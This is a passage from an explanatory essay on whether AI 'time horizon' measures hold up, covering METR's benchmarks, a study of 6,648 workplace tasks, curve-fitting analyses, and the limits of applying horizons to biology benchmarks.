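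A newer benchmark, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), does have such times. It tests agents on longer computer tasks, and two annotators timed each one to estimate how long a skilled user would need. Of the tasks that were hard for people, 76% were also hard for agents, but so were 44% of the tasks that people found easy, often because they required quick reactions or careful checking of what was on the screen. Tasks that take people a long time can also be easy for AI. *Where's my ten minute AGI*, an essay that used 2025 figures, noted that AI systems failed most of OSWorld's original two-minute tasks, yet could quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

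### Six thousand workplace tasks

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested the link between length and success on a much wider range of work in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation, and kept the tasks on which GPT-4 judged that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then wrote concrete examples of these tasks, each about 150 words long and containing all the necessary information. Forty-one models released between June 2023 and August 2025 wrote answers of up to 700 words.

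People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, based on how a manager would see them, and reported how long the task would take a person. They weren't told that AI had written the answers. The July 2026 version of the study covers 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings.

A rating of 7 or more means that someone could use the answer without editing it, and 60% of answers reached this standard. Making a task ten times as long lowered the natural log-odds of success by 0.27, which is a drop from the average of 60% to about 53%. With the slope METR usually finds on its own tasks, the same increase in length would reduce success from 60% to about 17%.

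The next table converts these results to the factor by which doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure.

| Tasks | Factor per doubling |
|---|---|
| METR's tasks, average across models | 1.8 |
| METR's tasks, as Mertens and colleagues re-estimated them | 1.4 |
| METR's minimum for a meaningful horizon | 1.28 |
| Workplace tasks | 1.08 |
| Workplace tasks in life, physical and social science | 1.07 |

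The two figures for METR's tasks probably differ because Mertens and colleagues fitted one curve to all the models together, which flattens it. They checked whether this also explains their own result, but the curves for individual models were mostly no steeper. In about half of the 22 job families, they found no statistically significant link between task length and success.

By METR's rule, a time horizon for these workplace tasks would be meaningless because the curve for all models is so flat. It crosses 50% at about 100 hours of human time and 80% at two or three seconds, which is shorter than any task in the survey. Raising a model's success rate on tasks at its horizon from 50% to 52% would double the horizon, whereas on METR's tasks the rate would have to rise to about 65%.

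Mertens and colleagues calculated a doubling time of 2.7 months, shorter than most of METR's. But they warn that when the curve is almost flat, very little improvement can produce a very short doubling time. They prefer to track success rates on tasks of a fixed length. On tasks of an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

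### How far to trust the flat curve

**Text-only tasks.** In one of the week-long examples, the model has to design a nine-month training programme for future managers at a manufacturing firm. The prompt supplies the budget, the staff turnover and the constraints, and the model writes a plan of a page or two. A person who takes a week to do this presumably spends much of it collecting that information, talking to colleagues and revising. The survey therefore leaves out some of the work that makes such tasks take so long. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that they could not represent work that depends on opening files or on repeated exchanges with other people. They note that 84% of answers were under 600 words, so the word limit was rarely a constraint, but a short answer may still be only a small part of the job.

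A stricter quality standard does not make the curve steeper. When Mertens and colleagues required the quality of an average worker, 49.7% of answers passed and the slope was 0.26. When they required better-than-average quality, 27% passed and the slope was 0.21. A bigger worry is that raters may apply the same standard less strictly to long tasks, because mistakes in them are harder to spot. One five-minute task asks for a restaurant bill to be split three ways, and a weak answer charged $6 for a half portion that should have cost $3. A rater can easily catch that error, but can't tell in a few minutes whether a training programme would produce good managers.

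Nobody timed the workers, and nearly all of them estimated the task's length after reading the AI's answers. Random errors in these estimates would flatten the curve of success rate against task length. But they would fully explain why Mertens and colleagues found a flatter slope than METR only if half of the estimates were wrong by a factor of more than 5.5, a far larger error than METR's researchers made in theirs. If a good answer made a task seem quicker, the curve would be steeper, because successes would cluster at short times.

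Errors in the reported times are therefore unlikely to explain most of the gap between the two studies. Lenient rating of long answers could explain more, but nobody has measured it. Mertens and colleagues think the main reason for the gap is that METR's tasks mostly have definite right answers, while office work is more open-ended. They also found that leaving out the shortest tasks barely changed METR's slope.

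A flat curve doesn't mean AI can take over long tasks. In *How will AI automation hit*, an article from MIT's business school, Murray quotes Mertens as warning that the success rates do not show what share of tasks anyone can or should automate today. In practice, the information a task requires may be incomplete or hard to bring together.

### Unequal steps in software

*How to game the METR plot*, an essay from December 2025, questioned whether human time predicts success even on METR's own tasks, once they take longer than a minute. A commenter reran the analysis without SWAA, the set of tasks that take seconds, and the share of the variation in success that human time explains fell from 83% to about 51%. But the slope hardly changed, with average success falling by 7.6 percentage points per doubling of human time instead of 7.2. One of SWAA's creators replied that the share of variation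 explained always falls when the range of lengths narrows, even if the relationship is real, and would be zero if every task took 47 minutes.

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how hard each task is for AI. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relationship to curve and estimated its shape from the data.

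The curve relating human time to difficulty for AI was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Such curves predicted results on held-out task families better than the straight line did on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as those of the GPT-4 era.

If a model completes 50% of three-minute tasks and 47% of 30-minute tasks, raising its success rate by three percentage points at every task length would increase its horizon tenfold, from three minutes to 30. The next tenfold increase, to five hours, would require its success rate on five-hour tasks to rise from about 12% to 50%, if success falls with task length as steeply as METR usually finds. Both increases appear as steps of the same height on METR's chart.

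Nguyen and Fithian also estimated a single ability score for each AI, without converting it to hours. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a better measure of general ability on its tasks than of the exact length of task a model can do. That would support the trend but make the hours on the axis less literal.

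The relationship between human time and difficulty matters most for the best models, whose horizons now exceed the longest tasks Nguyen and Fithian could study, which take people about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the line relating difficulty to human time should stay straight beyond that point, and a method that assumes it does would not detect a change in slope. If the line flattens, a small improvement could take a model from a one-week horizon to a one-month horizon, and if it steepens, a large improvement could look like a stall.

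### Five questions, asked of the biology benchmarks

Nguyen and Fithian list five things to check before trusting a time horizon, or any similar measure:

1. Do the tasks represent the real work that people care about?
2. Can one number for each task's difficulty and one for each AI's ability describe the results well?
3. Does human time mean the same thing for every task, and did researchers measure it well?
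4. Does human time predict which tasks AI will fail?
5. Is the relationship between human time and difficulty the same for short and long tasks?

They tested how well human time predicts AI success on METR's tasks and how consistent that relationship is, but assumed favourable answers to the other questions. The published biology benchmarks allow only partial answers.

BixBench3 perhaps has the best case for representing real work. Koch and colleagues compared its scientific fields with those of 500 randomly chosen papers on bioRxiv, where biologists post papers before peer review. The benchmark covers many of the same fields, with extra weight on drug discovery. However, 16 of its 20 tasks involve data on gene activity, and its tasks don't require choosing methods. GeneBench-Pro does require this, but Li and Ho simulated its data.

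Models in BixBench3 often struggle with different tasks, so a task's difficulty and a model's ability aren't enough to describe the results. The correlation between two models' scores across tasks ranged from −0.27 to 0.99, depending on the pair. GLM 5.2 and GPT-5.5 had overall scores within 0.02 of each other, but on a study of gene control in fruit-fly cells they scored 0.50 and 0.25, respectively. Some of this variation is luck, since each model attempted each task only once.

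Results look more consistent in BIABench, where Pan and colleagues tested six agents that all used GPT-5.6 Sol and found that scores varied much more between tasks than between agents. This suggests that some image tasks are hard for all six, though agents that share a language model are likely to share its weaknesses. On one task, two agents failed because the AI companies' safety filters blocked them, which no measure of difficulty would have predicted.

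The largest gap in the evidence is how long tasks take people. Even GeneBench-Pro has only a rough range of times for a typical problem, and laboratory times depend on whether researchers count waiting. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents and long tasks, found that few benchmarks in any field report human time, and argues that time horizons cannot spread to other fields until more benchmarks report it.

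*BRIDGE* (2026) predicts human times for new benchmarks without timing people on them. It estimates each task's difficulty from AI results, then converts difficulty to time using a relationship fitted on tasks with known human times. This could be a cheap way to get approximate human times for biology benchmarks. But it could not show whether human time tracks difficulty for AI in biology, because the predictions depend on the assumption that it does.

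The last two questions therefore remain unanswered for biology. The closest evidence is the slope of 0.24 that Mertens and colleagues found for life, physical and social science. The slope is nearly flat, but it comes from short written answers, not data analysis, and biology is only part of the category.

A measure other than human time might track difficulty better. Nguyen and Fithian note that their approach can use any outside measure of a task, and that human time may not be the best one for robotics. But not every plausible measure of a task's size tracks difficulty. In BixBench3, scores fell sharply on the largest datasets but did not fall steadily as the number of analysis steps increased.

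### Are long tasks hard, or only tedious?

A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* gave the example of a pocket calculator. People take longer to multiply longer numbers, but the calculator gets every answer right until the result no longer fits. People's times would be useless for predicting where it fails. Some biology tasks are similar. Outlining cells by hand takes ten times as long for 1,000 images as for 100, but if the images are similar, a program that works on 100 of them will probably work on the rest.

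METR tries to exclude such work by ruling out tasks that people could easily split up. This rule also excludes searching for a few facts in ten million words. In the remaining tasks, later steps should depend on earlier ones.

Mertens and colleagues show how this could produce both steep and flat curves. In their mathematical model, a task is a chain of steps, and the AI fails if it makes a fatal mistake before the end. The faster the number of dependent steps grows with task length, the steeper the success curve. That would explain why length matters a lot for programming, little for office writing and hardly at all for questions about videos. The model fits the results well, but none of these studies counted the steps. A success curve alone also cannot distinguish risk that builds up during a task from differences between tasks, as Zhao showed.

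If this explanation is right, human time should track difficulty for AI in biological analyses where every choice affects the next, as in programming, but not in those that repeat the same step for each sample.

### Real work has more loose ends

METR's tasks are self-contained and well defined, and agents in its original study did worse on the messier ones. In METR's January note on the measure's limits, Kwa adds that people usually collaborate on projects that last months, whereas none of METR's tasks involves repeated exchanges with a person. Kwa writes that there is therefore no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year time horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager or someone who works alone for three years.

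The choice of tasks introduces another bias. METR mostly builds tasks that models cannot do yet but might manage in one or two years. These tasks therefore probably leave out work that AI will take much longer to master, which could make AI look closer to doing everything than it is.

If the gap between METR's tasks and real work were constant, it would not change the doubling time. But METR wrote in its cross-domain study that it did not know whether the gap was constant or whether progress on real work was slower. Its November results on tasks that need judgement do not settle this, because METR gave no growth rate for them. *The Horizon Gap* also treats the step from benchmark tasks to messier ones as an open question.

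### Training on the tested range

In 2025, the best models' horizons rose from about one hour to more than four. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks in the original suite were one to four hours long. Their topics were public, and most were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems. An AI company could lengthen its models' horizons by training them on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to, since companies want those skills anyway.

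With so few tasks, a single topic can move the result a lot. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on roughly 60% of tasks that took humans one to two hours, but on none of the six that took two to four hours, which were mostly cybersecurity contests. Its fitted horizon was 59 minutes. The essay's author suspects that Anthropic had avoided training the model in cybersecurity because of the potential for misuse. If this guess is right, the company's choice of training data shortened the horizon.

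The essay also argues that the exponential trend is largely a product of the method. It reproduces the trend from models' overall scores alone, using the same curve steepness for every model. A METR researcher, speaking personally, answered this complaint about the curve but didn't address the one about training. The researcher replied that other curves also give an exponential trend. The trend arises because the tasks' lengths are spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale and models' scores on them have risen at a steady rate.

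Kwa largely agrees with the critics about training. Companies can train models on anything that a program can score. Kwa writes that to avoid overestimating what models can do in real work, METR would have to build more realistic tasks than the ones companies use for training, which is hard. Most models' horizons barely changed when METR left out its public tasks, so memorised answers are probably not the main problem. A model that has practised thousands of similar private tasks has really become better at that kind of work, but it may not have improved as much at anything else, which is a reason not to apply a software horizon to biology.

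### Twice the horizon, a fifth more speed

Another commenter on the same essay compared the models' raw scores on METR's tasks. OpenAI's o3 scored 66%, GPT-5 70% and Claude Opus 4.5 75%. At these scores, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is about twice GPT-5's and three times o3's. The commenter doubted that AI had become three times as capable in a year.

Kwa defended the logarithmic scale by arguing that if each more complex task combines several simpler ones, the time it takes grows exponentially with complexity. Buying groceries, for example, combines driving to the shop, shopping and driving home. But Kwa also saw no reason why an agent with twice the horizon should feel twice as good, since its failures would take longer to fix. Nobody has measured how a longer horizon translates into faster work, but Kwa guessed that doubling it makes people only about 1.2 times as fast on tasks much longer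 than the horizon. At that rate, five doublings would lengthen the horizon 32 times but make people only about 2.5 times as fast.

Long-range forecasts are also sensitive to assumptions about how the time horizon grows. An AI that could do everything people can would have an infinite horizon, so Kwa thinks there is a good argument that growth will eventually become faster than exponential. In the AI Futures timelines model, changing one assumption about how quickly this shift happens can move the forecast date for AI automating coding from 2028 to 2050.

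Kwa still defends the measured trend in software and research. The tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even errors that grow with task length should not change the doubling time much. Kwa considers the long-run doubling time of six to seven months more important than any model's exact horizon. In January, extending that trend gave a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. At the pace METR reported in November, models would reach that horizon by mid-2027, if the estimated lengths of METR's longest tasks are about right.
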